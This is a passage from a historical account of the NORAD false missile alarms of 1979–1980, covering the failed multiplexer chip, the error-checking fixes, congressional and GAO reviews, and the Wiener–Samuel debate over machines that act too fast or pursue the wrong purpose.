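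According to the National Security Archive, Vance approved the harsher reply by mistake and reportedly disliked it, but did not want to reopen the argument. On 4 December Robert Barry, an official in the State Department's European bureau, delivered it to Aleksandr Bessmertnykh at the Soviet embassy. The reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American strategic forces were under reliable control. It did not address his demand that there be no errors. Sending it through Barry was also a snub, since Brezhnev had written directly to Carter.

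The Soviets wrote back later that month that the reply was unsatisfactory. They said they had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern", not to start a polemic.

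## The failed-chip alarms of June 1980

Less than seven months after the test-data alarm, NORAD's equipment falsely reported Soviet missiles three times in ten days, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. The cause was a hardware fault in the multiplexer, the device that prepared NORAD's warnings for transmission.

### How zeros turned into missiles

NORAD constantly sent messages to test its lines to the command posts, including the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa. These messages looked like attack reports with zeros for the number of missiles, so one wrong digit was enough to turn a test into an attack report.

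Harold Brown described the fault to President Carter on 7 June in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The multiplexer had two channels, each with a minicomputer, and the one on channel B had begun replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Engineers eventually blamed a single 46-cent chip, which Hart and Goldwater identify as a 74175.

Suppose that the space for submarine missiles contains 000. The fault could change it in several ways:

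- A 2 in the last place gives 002, or 2 missiles.
- A 2 in the first place gives 200.
- A 2 in each of the first two places gives 220.

The failed chip could make a four-digit field show 2,000 or 2,020. The errors were random, so each command post could receive different numbers in different parts of the message.

The type of chip may explain why the false digits were 2s. A 74175 stores four bits, enough for one decimal digit. In the usual codes 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so an error in the third bit alone would turn a 0 into a 2. The fault must have been intermittent, because a bit stuck at 1 would have changed every 0 that passed through that part of the chip.

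Two of the numbers Brown reported do not fit the pattern of 0s changing to 2s. The display at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May, and the NMCC display showed 6 on 6 June. In binary, 9 is 1001 and 6 is 0110, so both differ from 0 by two bits, and the 9 doesn't contain the bit that makes a 2. The 6 could be a total, if the display added up three spaces that each contained a false 2. The 9,000 is much harder to reach this way, because it would take at least five spaces with the right combination of 2s. That number may be a mistake in the memorandum. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura 1980), a NORAD paper from July 1980, gives 200, 2,000 and 2,020 as examples of the false counts and does not mention 9,000.

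NORAD's staff could not see these numbers because they had no display of outgoing messages. No program compared the multiplexer's output with its input. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so it correctly showed no missiles while SAC's showed hundreds. This separate route kept false data from the officers who had to judge whether an attack was under way, but it also hid the fault from the only people who could fix it.

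### 28 May and 3 June

During the first alarm, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and Fort Ritchie's showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody called a conference. NORAD began a technical investigation but evidently kept using the multiplexer. The public did not hear about this alarm until 2012, when the National Security Archive published the first papers to mention it.

The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer. Hart and Goldwater say it began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. Budura puts the first false warning at 05:25 but gives no time zone. If that is Greenwich time, it was 1:25 a.m. in Washington, almost exactly an hour earlier than Hart and Goldwater's time, so somebody probably converted the times incorrectly. The intervals between events are more useful than the clock times. The table below combines Budura's chronology with the missile counts from the Department of Defense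 memorandum.

| Minutes after SAC's first false warning | Event |
|---|---|
| –4 | The NMCC's display briefly shows missiles that pose no threat |
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 SLBMs, and 200 soon afterwards |
| 2 | SAC sounds the alarm for its crews, who start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that all is clear |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs, supposedly from BMEWS |
| 12 | The NMCC's display shows 200 SLBMs |
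| 14 | The NMCC convenes a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 18 | The false displays stop |
| 24 | The NMCC raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's duty officer was following standing instructions, but it is less clear what the officer knew at that moment. Hart and Goldwater describe a telephone call, before the order to the crews, in which NORAD told SAC that it had no sign of any SLBMs. According to Budura, NORAD reported all clear a minute after the order. The senators may not have meant their account to be strictly chronological, but if they did, SAC started the engines knowing that NORAD had detected no SLBMs.

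SAC's display then cleared for a while, and the head of SAC told the crews to shut down their engines but stay in the aircraft. This was probably about four minutes into the alarm, when Budura records a change in SAC's posture. Two minutes later the 2,020 ICBMs appeared. SAC had no direct feed from BMEWS, so its officers could not compare this number with the radar data, but they could see that the satellites had detected no launches.

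The NMCC's display later showed 220 ICBMs that had already landed, probably because the fault had changed the number of missiles but left zeros in the time-to-impact field. Officers in Washington would have found it fairly easy to doubt a report that 220 warheads had already hit the United States.

The President's airborne command post, near Washington, prepared to leave but did not take off. According to a Pentagon fact sheet of 4 June that the National Security Archive published, its crew began emergency preparations when they heard of a large number of SLBMs. By the time the aircraft had taxied into position, the SLBMs had disappeared from the NMCC's displays, and the senior watch officer held it there. The fact sheet gives no times, but the NMCC's display first showed 200 SLBMs twelve minutes into the alarm, so the aircraft probably reached its takeoff position some minutes after that.

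The decision to move up to a threat assessment conference is the hardest to explain. NORAD had assessed the data as false nine minutes earlier, and by Budura's account the false displays had already stopped. Hart and Goldwater write that the NMCC's duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference also started steps to protect the forces, so it was an odd choice for that purpose.

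Brown adds that the officers asked NORAD for an assessment at this point. They may have wanted a formal answer from NORAD's commander, if the earlier assessment had come only from the duty staff. Hart and Goldwater do say that, after the higher conference had begun, the commander confirmed there was no threat.

The higher conference led Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post, Blue Eagle. Hart and Goldwater place the takeoff after the commander's confirmation, while Budura places it three minutes before NORAD's formal report. In both accounts, the command posts had already concluded that the data were false. Blue Eagle nevertheless stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive. During the same conference, Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of SLBMs, although Budura lists no sensor or command post that was showing any.

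Some contemporary accounts describe the alarm's length and reach differently. In a State Department memorandum, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) told the Secretary of State that each of the June alarms lasted about three minutes. The figure probably comes from the Pentagon's estimate of how quickly officers recognised the data as false, which Brown gave as two to three minutes in his memorandum to Carter of 13 June.

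The New York Times reported on 18 June that missile crews had gone on higher alert and that submarine crews had also received word of the warning. The official papers mention only aircraft. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski sent Carter a Pentagon summary that reported no change in the overall defence posture. The missile crews may still have gone on higher alert briefly, but the newspaper report is the only evidence that they did.

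### 6 June

After the alarm of 3 June, NORAD's engineers analysed recordings of the data and installed a software trap, a program meant to recognise the error and interrupt the transmission. They also returned the computers to their 3 June configuration. Hart and Goldwater explain that NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault to find its source.

The false alarm happened again on the afternoon of 6 June. The lines to SAC and the Pentagon were still live, and the trap failed to stop the false data. In a memorandum the next day, Brown told Carter that the trap had failed but did not mention that NORAD had been trying to reproduce the fault.

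SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. A few seconds later, the NMCC's display showed 6 missiles and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. Two minutes after the first display, SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again and the NMCC convened a missile display conference. Ninety seconds later, NORAD reported that there was no attack, and the conference ended within another minute.

Hart and Goldwater put the start at 3:38 p.m. in Washington. Budura gives 19:49, which would be 3:49 p.m. if that is Greenwich time. The eleven-minute difference is unexplained but does not affect the order of events.

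The conference was much shorter than on 3 June, perhaps because the command posts now had a permanent secure telephone line between them. The Pentagon had introduced this arrangement, known as Voice Tell, so that officers could quickly override false data from the computers. SAC still alerted the crews because it acted before NORAD's denial came.

SAC also took longer than the others to stand down. False data kept appearing for ten minutes after the conference ended, and SAC ended its alert three minutes after the data stopped, seventeen minutes after the first display. Its officers may have wanted to see clear displays before sending the crews away.

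William Odom told Zbigniew Brzezinski that day that the false data were "almost identical" to those of 3 June. He wrote in the White House memorandum on the second alarm that only some SAC crews started their engines and that the President's airborne command post did not move.

NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which bypassed the multiplexer's minicomputers. According to the Department of Defense memorandum, NORAD lost some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail as a result.

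The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, brought up the false alarms with the American ambassador in Moscow, and Anatoly Dobrynin asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about them on 16 June. Muskie replied that human judgment kept false signals from creating any danger of war.

### The evidence against the chip

Carter asked whether the two computer systems were connected and what had triggered the false warnings. Brzezinski answered that the systems were connected, but that the connection did not seem to have made them behave alike. Nobody yet knew what had triggered the warnings, and the diagnosis took some time.

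According to a memorandum to Brown, a task force of outside computer experts met at NORAD on 11 and 12 June. The task force identified a suspect chip as the most likely cause but was not completely certain. In July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the chip fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside this sentence, according to the National Security Archive.

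This can be reconciled with the senators' account, in which NORAD did reproduce the error, because the error of 6 June occurred in the whole system, while Brown was describing later tests of the suspected circuit. An intermittent fault can easily disappear when engineers remove a part and test it on its own, since the temperature, voltage and connections may differ.

By October, Hart and Goldwater could report with more confidence that the 74175 chip had caused the June alarms, as Ford Aerospace had found while working with NORAD's engineers. Silver tarnish on the chip's pins had led investigators to suspect a bad connection, but four separate analyses ruled that out. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, a Pentagon document concluded that the chip "simply wore out".

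Engineers found other problems in the 427M system. An audit of more than 400 circuits revealed wiring errors, and specialists rewired the system that distributed power from the 5-volt and 12-volt supplies. Chips of this type run on 5 volts, and an unsteady supply can cause errors in a working chip. But Hart and Goldwater do not connect the power supply to the alarms, and the failed chip remains by far the best explanation, because all three alarms occurred in the same computer configuration and nearly all the false numbers consist of 2s and zeros.

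### What NORAD and SAC changed

The simplest repair was a new format for the line-test message. NORAD's new message reported only the condition of the communications system and had no space for a number of missiles, so a stray 2 could no longer make a routine test look like a warning of attack.

NORAD also added a program that followed each message through its preparation and checked that the output matched the input. A new display showed the staff what they were sending to the other posts, and an alarm sounded whenever a real warning message went out, so NORAD would be able to see if the multiplexer generated another false attack report.

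The other technical safeguards were parity and cyclic redundancy checks, two ways of detecting errors in a message. A parity check adds one bit so that the total number of 1s is even. The digit 0, stored as 0000, gets a parity bit of 0. If a fault changes the digit to 0010 but not the parity bit, the total becomes odd and the receiver rejects the message.

Parity misses an error that changes two bits. If 0000 becomes 0110, the digit changes from 0 to 6, but the number of 1s is still even. A cyclic redundancy check is better at catching such errors. The sender treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carrying or borrowing, and sends the remainder with the message. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders.

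Here is a small example with 1011 as the divisor. The sender first adds three zeros to the end of the message to make room for the remainder:

- For a count of 000, the remainder is 000.
- For a count of 002, the remainder is 110.
- For a count of 006, the remainder is 001.

If the sender calculates the remainder for 000 and the fault then changes the count to 002 or 006, the remainder no longer matches, so the receiver can reject the message. Real systems use longer divisors, which catch far more kinds of error.

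The system has to calculate the remainder before the message reaches the part that might fail. If the multiplexer had calculated it after inserting the false 2s, the message would have passed the check. Hart and Goldwater describe the new checks as "end-to-end", which suggests that the designers had taken this into account. Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a computer and communications company, helped design and verify the cyclic redundancy check.

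SAC also changed its procedure. Under most conditions, its duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. According to Budura, SAC would wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the warning, or until its own direct feeds showed an attack. Under this rule, SAC probably would not have alerted its crews on 3 or 6 June. But the rule could have delayed the alert by a minute or so in a real attack, when the bombers would have had very little time to escape.

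In 1981 GAO concluded that the new message format and error checks should prevent a repeat of the June alarms. That conclusion was reasonable but covered only one kind of fault, and GAO later testified that NORAD's system was still producing false events.

### Brzezinski's call at three in the morning

Robert Gates tells the most dramatic story about these alarms in his 1996 memoir *From the Shadows*. He heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and said the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew the President would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He asked Odom to confirm the launch and the targets, and to make sure SAC was launching its planes.

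Odom called back and said the number was 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say the other warning systems showed no launches. Gates wrote that somebody had put exercise tapes into the computer by mistake, which would make this the alarm of 9 November 1979. The National Security Archive accepted that date in 2012 and placed the November alarm in the middle of the night.

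The November alarm happened in the daytime. It is usually timed at 8:50 a.m., which would be 10:50 a.m. in Washington if that is Colorado time. The threat assessment conference on 3 June ran from about 2:50 to 2:58 a.m. in Washington, very close to the hour in the story.

The missile counts also fit June better. On 3 June SAC's display showed 200 SLBMs and then 2,020 ICBMs, a total of 2,220. This is close to the 2,200 in Gates's account, whereas the largest figure for November is 1,400.

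A note by Odom, among papers the National Security Archive published in 2020, provides further evidence for June. Odom wrote of the conference on 3 June, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie", so he was on the line that night and could have telephoned Brzezinski. But if the note was for Brzezinski, as Odom's reports on other alarms were, it reads more like an account for someone who had slept through the alarm than for someone Odom had woken three times with news of a nuclear attack.

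Odom usually reported night alarms in writing afterward. He sent Brzezinski memoranda about the conferences of October 1979 and March 1980, and neither describes waking him. In the October memorandum, Odom pointed out that the Pentagon should have brought Brzezinski into a call but had not.

The other papers from June 1980 do not mention a telephone call to Brzezinski either. His report to Carter discusses the computers and encloses the Pentagon's summary. A few days later, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission, arguing that the Joint Chiefs and SAC should not review the problem alone. A warning that had nearly led Brzezinski to wake the President would have been a strong argument for that commission. These omissions are weak evidence, though, because the two men could have discussed the matter in person and the government has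 withheld parts of Odom's memorandum.

The timing is a more serious problem. The NMCC would most likely have brought Odom in when it convened the threat assessment conference, as it had in October. By then NORAD had already judged the data false, and the false displays had apparently stopped. The conference lasted only eight minutes, which leaves little time for three calls about a growing attack. For the story to be accurate, Odom would have had to learn of the warning much earlier, or officers on the line would have had to repeat the old numbers without saying that NORAD had rejected them.

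Kimball (2019) revised the story in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* after the Archive published the new papers. He moved the call to 3 June but still attributed the alarm to software that simulated a Soviet attack. That software caused the November 1979 alarm and cannot explain the one in June.

Brzezinski or Gates may have combined several events. One could be Odom's night call of 3 October 1979, the subject of the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The exercise tapes evidently come from November 1979, and the hour and the missile counts from June 1980. Odom may well have telephoned Brzezinski on 3 June, but it is doubtful that Brzezinski came within a minute of calling the President.

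## What Congress and its auditors found

Between June 1980 and March 1982, two senators, the congressional auditors and a House committee looked into the false alarms. They agreed that a bad chip had caused the June 1980 alarms and that stray test data had caused the November 1979 alarm. They disagreed about why NORAD's computer system was so poor and how much danger the alarms had created.

### The senators' review

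On 20 June 1980, two weeks after the last alarm, Senator John Stennis, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, asked two of its members to investigate. They were Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, and Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican. Hart went to NORAD and the NMCC for briefings, and committee staff visited SAC and talked to defense officials. The two senators delivered a classified report and a public version on 9 October. Their investigation was not very independent, because almost all their information came from the organisations that ran or supervised the warning system.

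Hart and Goldwater still criticised what seemed to be "an air of confusion" after officers had recognised the June data as false. They wondered, without reaching a conclusion, whether the same officers could have handled a real attack during the search for the source of the bad data. Checklists would help people under that kind of pressure, but the senators doubted that anyone could write one for every possible situation.

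The management of the system worried them too. Four Air Force commands shared the work:

- SAC managed and maintained the sensors.
- Air Force Communications Command looked after the communications and electronic systems.
- Aerospace Defense Command, which included the American part of NORAD, ran the Cheyenne Mountain command post and interpreted the data.
- Air Force Systems Command developed new equipment.

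NORAD's commander directed the operation of the whole system but did not manage most of the people and equipment it depended on. The senators traced this arrangement to ten years of cuts in bomber defenses. Congress had pressed the Air Force to shrink the headquarters of Aerospace Defense Command, and the command's missile-warning work was broken up along with its other work, even though missile warning was becoming more important.

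The senators found no evidence that the split had contributed to the June alarms, but they recommended that the Secretary of Defense consider putting the resources under one commander. Although SAC was an obvious candidate, the senators wanted to keep the job of deciding whether an attack was under way separate from the job of responding to it. They admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied whether the two jobs should be separate, but everyone they had asked agreed that they should be.

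### How the 427M system went wrong

In December 1980 Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, asked GAO for its own review. The auditors had five months and worked mainly at NORAD's headquarters, drawing heavily on three reviews they had carried out since 1978. At Brooks's request they did not seek official comments from the Pentagon, though they discussed their findings with defense officials.

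GAO treated the false alarms and the slow development of the 427M computers as separate problems. By 1981 the system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. The Air Force had planned to have it ready in 1976 but now expected to finish in November 1981.

GAO blamed part of the delay on how the Air Force managed the contracts. In 1975 there were eight contractors and four contract offices, and only one of the offices was at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, for the program office to move from Massachusetts to Colorado. The program managers moved in 1975, but the contract managers stayed behind. Two years later an independent Air Force group recommended a single contract manager, but the Massachusetts office rejected the idea. NORAD then signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that in effect duplicated one the Massachusetts office already had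 with the company. NORAD did not take over all the remaining contracts until September 1979.

GAO blamed the rest of the delay on the computers. In 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff began standardising the machines in the Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS), the network that linked American commanders around the world. NORAD protested that the standard computers would not meet its needs, but the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force insisted on using them.

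NORAD turned out to be right. The standard software was not designed for real-time work, in which a computer has to process data as they arrive. Programmers had to write extra routines to make up for this, which cost nearly $3 million a year, or about a quarter of NORAD's software resources. The computers were also too small for the job. By 1978 NORAD had postponed 49 missile-warning requirements and was using less accurate calculations to track most of the 4,000 or more objects in orbit.

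The Air Force's own Inspector General reached much the same view in September 1980. The Inspector General considered only two of nine acquisition programs in the warning system to be failures, the 427M and the FSS-7, a radar for detecting SLBMs. In October 1979, an FSS-7 at Mount Hebo, Oregon, had reported an old rocket body as a missile. The two programs therefore produced the false warnings behind three of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980. This may be partly a coincidence, since a better radar might also have made the error at Mount Hebo.

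The computers also had no uninterruptible power supply, which takes over instantly when the main power fails. An outage could shut them down for five or six minutes until the secondary source came on, a large part of an SLBM's flight time. Hanson, in *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*, a Reuter report from June 1981, described a lightning strike on Cheyenne Mountain in the late 1970s that put all the computers out for more than an hour and some for more than twelve. Pentagon officials replied that critics were exaggerating, that backup computers were available, and that only five of the 87 computers at NORAD (three more than GAO had counted) belonged to WWMCCS. Other officials said that the backups were antiquated and that those five mattered because they were linked to the satellites.

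Most of this has little to do with the alarms. The standard computers did not cause the June alarms, because the failed chip was in the multiplexer, and GAO blamed those alarms on the lack of software checks on outgoing messages. It blamed the November alarm on a procedural mistake. The November alarm is easier to connect to the delays, although GAO did not do so, because NORAD would probably not have been running development tests on its live system in 1979 if the program had finished on time.

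### The House hearings and the 1982 report

Brooks's subcommittee held hearings on 19 and 20 May 1981. Milton Socolar, the acting head of GAO, testified first. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), a summary of the testimony, the auditors had warned the Air Force about serious problems, but it took no effective action and accepted the deficient system in September 1979. GAO blamed poor planning and management, and said that forcing users' needs to fit a particular type of computer had become normal in Pentagon purchases.

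Socolar told the members that "the NORAD situation is very close to critical", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Home-front shield needs replacing, Congress told* (1981). General Hartinger defended the system as effective and pointed to improvements made since the alarms. Both could have been right, because the improvements dealt with the specific faults of 1979 and 1980, while Socolar was criticizing the whole computer system, which NORAD would not replace for years.

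Richard DeLauer spoke for the Pentagon on the second day. He had held his post for only two weeks, and he apologised that his written statement had arrived late. The House Committee on Government Operations transcript shows him holding up a duplicate of the failed circuit board with the chip marked. He conceded that there had also been a human error, that GAO had its facts right, and that NORAD had been under orders to buy the standard computers.

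DeLauer also reported that an outside team of computer experts had unanimously found the Air Force's corrections adequate in October 1980, and that Harold Brown had approved the 427M system's return to normal operation on 6 November. A new System Integration Office had opened in January 1981 to make the technology work together from end to end. The office partly answered the complaint about divided management, but it did not provide a single commander.

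In March 1982 the committee published its own report, *NORAD Computer Systems Are Dangerously Obsolete*. According to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. attack warning system 'obsolete'*, the members welcomed the steps NORAD had taken against the immediate causes of the alarms but thought similar mishaps could happen again, because the computers were obsolete, badly managed and overloaded every day. They accused the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force of dragging their feet and doubted that the Pentagon could provide "a timely, effective missile warning system".

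Congress was partly responsible for one of the deficiencies, the lack of a backup power system for the computers. The committee wanted the system, but Congress had cut the funds for it from the 1982 budget, so work on it had progressed little.

### The quarrel over purchasing rules

The most heated dispute was about the Brooks Act of 1965, which was named after the same Jack Brooks and set the rules for buying government computers. An agency had to approve the requirement, the Office of Management and Budget had to approve the money, and the General Services Administration had to approve the purchase.

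Hart and Goldwater thought these rules were far too slow for missile warning. A typical upgrade took five to seven years from concept to operation, by which time the equipment was usually out of date. The senators complained that the Pentagon had to buy warning computers the same way it bought payroll computers. They proposed a blanket exemption, like those NASA, the FBI and two intelligence agencies already had.

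Senators had blamed the chip for the June alarms and the purchasing rules for delay and obsolescence. Brooks overstated their argument when he wrote to GAO that a Senate report had alluded to the purchasing process as one of the primary causes of the failures. GAO tested his claim and found no law, regulation or policy that had caused the warning failures. DeLauer agreed at the hearing, even though the Pentagon wanted more freedom to buy computers.

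The senators' real complaint was harder to answer. GAO replied that purchasing the 427M had taken a normal 34 months, and that the delay had come afterwards, when installation, programming and testing took 121 months instead of the usual 30. These figures show that purchasing was not the main problem with the 427M. But the system was a poor test of the ordinary purchasing rules, because NORAD had been told to take the standard WWMCCS computers instead of buying its own. GAO's normal time for a whole project was 64 months, a little over five years, which is consistent with the senators' estimate.

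GAO also argued that an exemption would be useless for the time being, because NORAD would need about two years to define what it wanted to buy and temporary upgrades had removed the urgency. This argument is hard to reconcile with Socolar's warning four days later that the situation was almost critical. GAO evidently trusted the temporary upgrades to keep the system running until its replacement arrived in the late 1980s.

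Brooks also attributed the delays to the Pentagon's own paperwork. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses had found that a request for permission to buy a computer might need 135 signatures from within the department and take from six months to seven years. "135 signatures to buy a widget," Brooks told DeLauer, "a miserable system." DeLauer did not disagree. The Pentagon later corrected the figure to 168 people, but added that this was a single case from a two-week study.

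The Senate nevertheless included a section in its 1982 defense bill that exempted several kinds of military computer from the Brooks Act. The accompanying report cited the NORAD failures as a primary justification. At a hearing in June, Thomas Morris of GAO objected that the change was premature and pointed to more than 100 GAO reports since 1965 on bad planning and management in the Pentagon's computer purchases (Morris, 1981).

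The exemption became law in December 1981 despite GAO's opposition. It covered computers for intelligence, weapons and the command and control of forces, while routine work such as payroll stayed under the old rules. GAO worried about how the Pentagon would decide which systems qualified. GAO's *Agreement Needed on DOD Guidelines for Exempting Certain ADP Equipment* (1982) gave the example of a passenger reservation program that the Air Force had classed as command and control but that did not deserve the exemption.

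Five years later, in *ADP Procurement* (1986), GAO examined the 141 purchases the Pentagon had made under the exemption and found that they had taken about as long as purchases under the Brooks Act. This is fairly strong evidence that the Act was not the main cause of the delays. It is weaker evidence that simpler rules could not have helped, because the Pentagon had followed much the same procedures for both kinds of purchase.

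### How serious were the alarms?

Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States anywhere near nuclear war. They argued that the system as a whole had worked, because people had correctly judged the false data. GAO considered the alarms much more serious, writing in 1981 that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1985 Charles Bowsher, the Comptroller General, told Brooks's subcommittee that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

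GAO offered very little evidence for either statement. The phrase about a crisis appears in the 1981 report's summary, with a reference to three pages of the main text. Those pages describe the computers, list the threat assessment conferences with a sentence or two about each, and mention GAO's earlier reports. They do not describe a crisis, a foreign government's reaction or any decision that nearly went wrong.

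GAO may have used "international crisis" to mean a diplomatic quarrel with the Soviet Union. Brezhnev had written to Carter about the November alarm, and Moscow had complained publicly. This reading would make GAO's claim easier to defend, and the claim would not contradict the senators, who were writing about nuclear war. But the quarrel never came close to a real crisis, and GAO did not mention it.

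Bowsher's statement is stronger because it is about the forces, but it is vague. Fighters and airborne command posts had already taken off in response to the alarms, and SAC crews had started their engines. "Uncomfortably close" suggests that something worse nearly followed, but GAO did not say what. The public testimony introduced a closed session, so there may have been classified evidence. However, that session was about the system's effectiveness in 1985, and GAO's work on the alarms had been about computers and management. Its auditors had spent most of their time in Colorado, not in Nebraska, where the decisions about bombers were made.

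The senators' report is the better source on this question because the senators and their staff had visited the command posts and reconstructed the events of 3 June in some detail. But their denial covers only the two June alarms and depends on what officers told them afterwards.

### What changed after 1981

NORAD fixed the immediate faults fairly quickly, with the new message checks and the separate test center. The larger reforms were much slower.

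In August 1981 the Joint Chiefs released NORAD from the requirement to use standard computers, but the computers were still in place in 1985. Congress funded the uninterruptible power supply in the 1983 budget, and GAO expected it to be finished in November 1985, more than five years after GAO first recommended better power. NORAD also added backup routes around the 427M system, which were less capable but prevented the failure of one segment from disabling the whole system.

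The committee had also asked for quarterly progress reports. A Pentagon witness said in 1982 that this was "a little much for us to do", and three years later GAO found no sign that anyone had sent them.

Bowsher also testified that false events "have not stopped". He gave no number or examples, so it is unclear whether any came close to setting off an alert. They may have been brief errors that officers dismissed at once, of the kind NORAD had estimated at two or three a year in 1980.

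NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts processed data differently, so the same sensor reports could produce different assessments of an attack. The Air Force had known about this since 1980 but had resolved only about half of the differences by 1985. In June 1980, conflicting displays had helped officers recognise that the data were false. If displays could also conflict during a real attack, disagreement was a less reliable sign of an error. GAO warned that the differences could cause momentary confusion about the size of an attack.

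In 1982 the Pentagon promised to replace the computers by 1987, but by 1986 the date had slipped to between 1989 and 1992, according to GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986). In the meantime the warning displays depended on NOVA minicomputers, which their manufacturer no longer serviced. NORAD was making its own spare parts and taking others from retired machines. Many software changes took 18 to 24 months, because the programs for missile warning, air defense and other work were so interconnected that changing one could affect the rest.

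Three years later the Air Force was further behind. GAO reported in *Attack Warning* (1989) that no phase of the five modernization programs was operational after almost eight years of work. The Air Force had planned to spend more than $775 million by then and needed at least another $535 million and five more years. By 1991 its cost estimate had risen to $1.58 billion, which GAO considered significantly too low. GAO reported in *Costs to Modernize NORAD's Computer System Significantly Understated* that there was still no single manager accountable for the whole system, more than ten years after Hart and Goldwater had complained about divided responsibility.

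## The fear of machines that act too fast and too literally

The fear that a computer might start a nuclear war is older than the false alarms. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He described the danger in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. The journal Science published a version of the lecture in May 1960, five months before the alarm at Thule.

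In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. People who believed this tended to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. His counterexample was IBM's checkers program, which adjusted its strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

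### Wiener's two claims

Wiener argued that a machine doesn't have to be cleverer than people to escape their control, because it may finish its task before they understand what it is doing. He compared this to driving a car and seeing a wall too late to stop.

Besides reacting too slowly, people might have the power to stop a machine but lack the information to know that they should. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles may be healthy but no longer send the brain signals about the body's position, so the patient can't stand up.

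Wiener also claimed that a machine pursues the purpose its makers put into it, which may differ from what they want. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody wants. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man uses a talisman to wish for £200 and receives the money as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival for "a nominal victory on points".

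Speed and literalness are much more worrying together than apart. People can usually correct a badly chosen purpose if they can stop the machine in time, and speed does little harm if the purpose is exactly right. Wiener warned that if we use a machine we can't stop once we have started it, "we had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one we really want.

Norbert Wiener repeated the warning in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published by U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, a few weeks before he died. He said there were no experts in atomic war because nobody had any experience of it. He wanted machines that would show people the consequences of pushing the button and tell them when not to push it. Asked whether machines could declare war, he answered that they would not "unless we create a setup by which they will".

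### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in Science on 16 September 1960, nineteen days before the Thule alarm. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what has been put into it, except in "an infrequent case of malfunctioning". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, "as specified in advance", or follow from them by rules the programmer also specified.

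This is a good answer to anyone who expects a computer to develop a will of its own, and Wiener had invited that answer by comparing machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters. But it is a weak answer to the claim about purpose. The monkey's paw is dangerous because somebody words a wish badly, and a machine with no will can grant such a wish. What a programmer specifies in advance can also differ from what the programmer wants. The argument doesn't address the claim about speed either, because a machine can follow its instructions exactly and still be too fast for anyone to stop.

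In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He still held this view nine months after the failed-chip alarms, when he wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". His evidence was that computers had done a great deal for human progress. That was true, but it has little bearing on whether they were safe in a missile-warning system, and Samuel did not mention the alarms.

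### What a proof would have missed at Thule

By the 1980s, computer scientists had actual incidents to argue about. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), a researcher at Xerox and Stanford, discussed the 1960 moonrise alarm in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a Budapest congress of physicians against nuclear war. He concluded that the alarm could have happened even if someone had mathematically proved the warning program correct.

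A proof that a program is correct compares the specification, which describes what the program should achieve, with the program itself, which gives the steps. It shows that any computer following the steps will satisfy the specification, but it can't show that the specification describes the right goal.

Smith's example is a program that factors numbers:

- The specification says: given a number *C*, find *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*.
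- The programmer proves that the program satisfies this, then enters 14 and expects 2 and 7.
- The program answers 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification perfectly.
- The programmer adds a rule that neither answer may be 1.
- The program could now answer −1 and −14.

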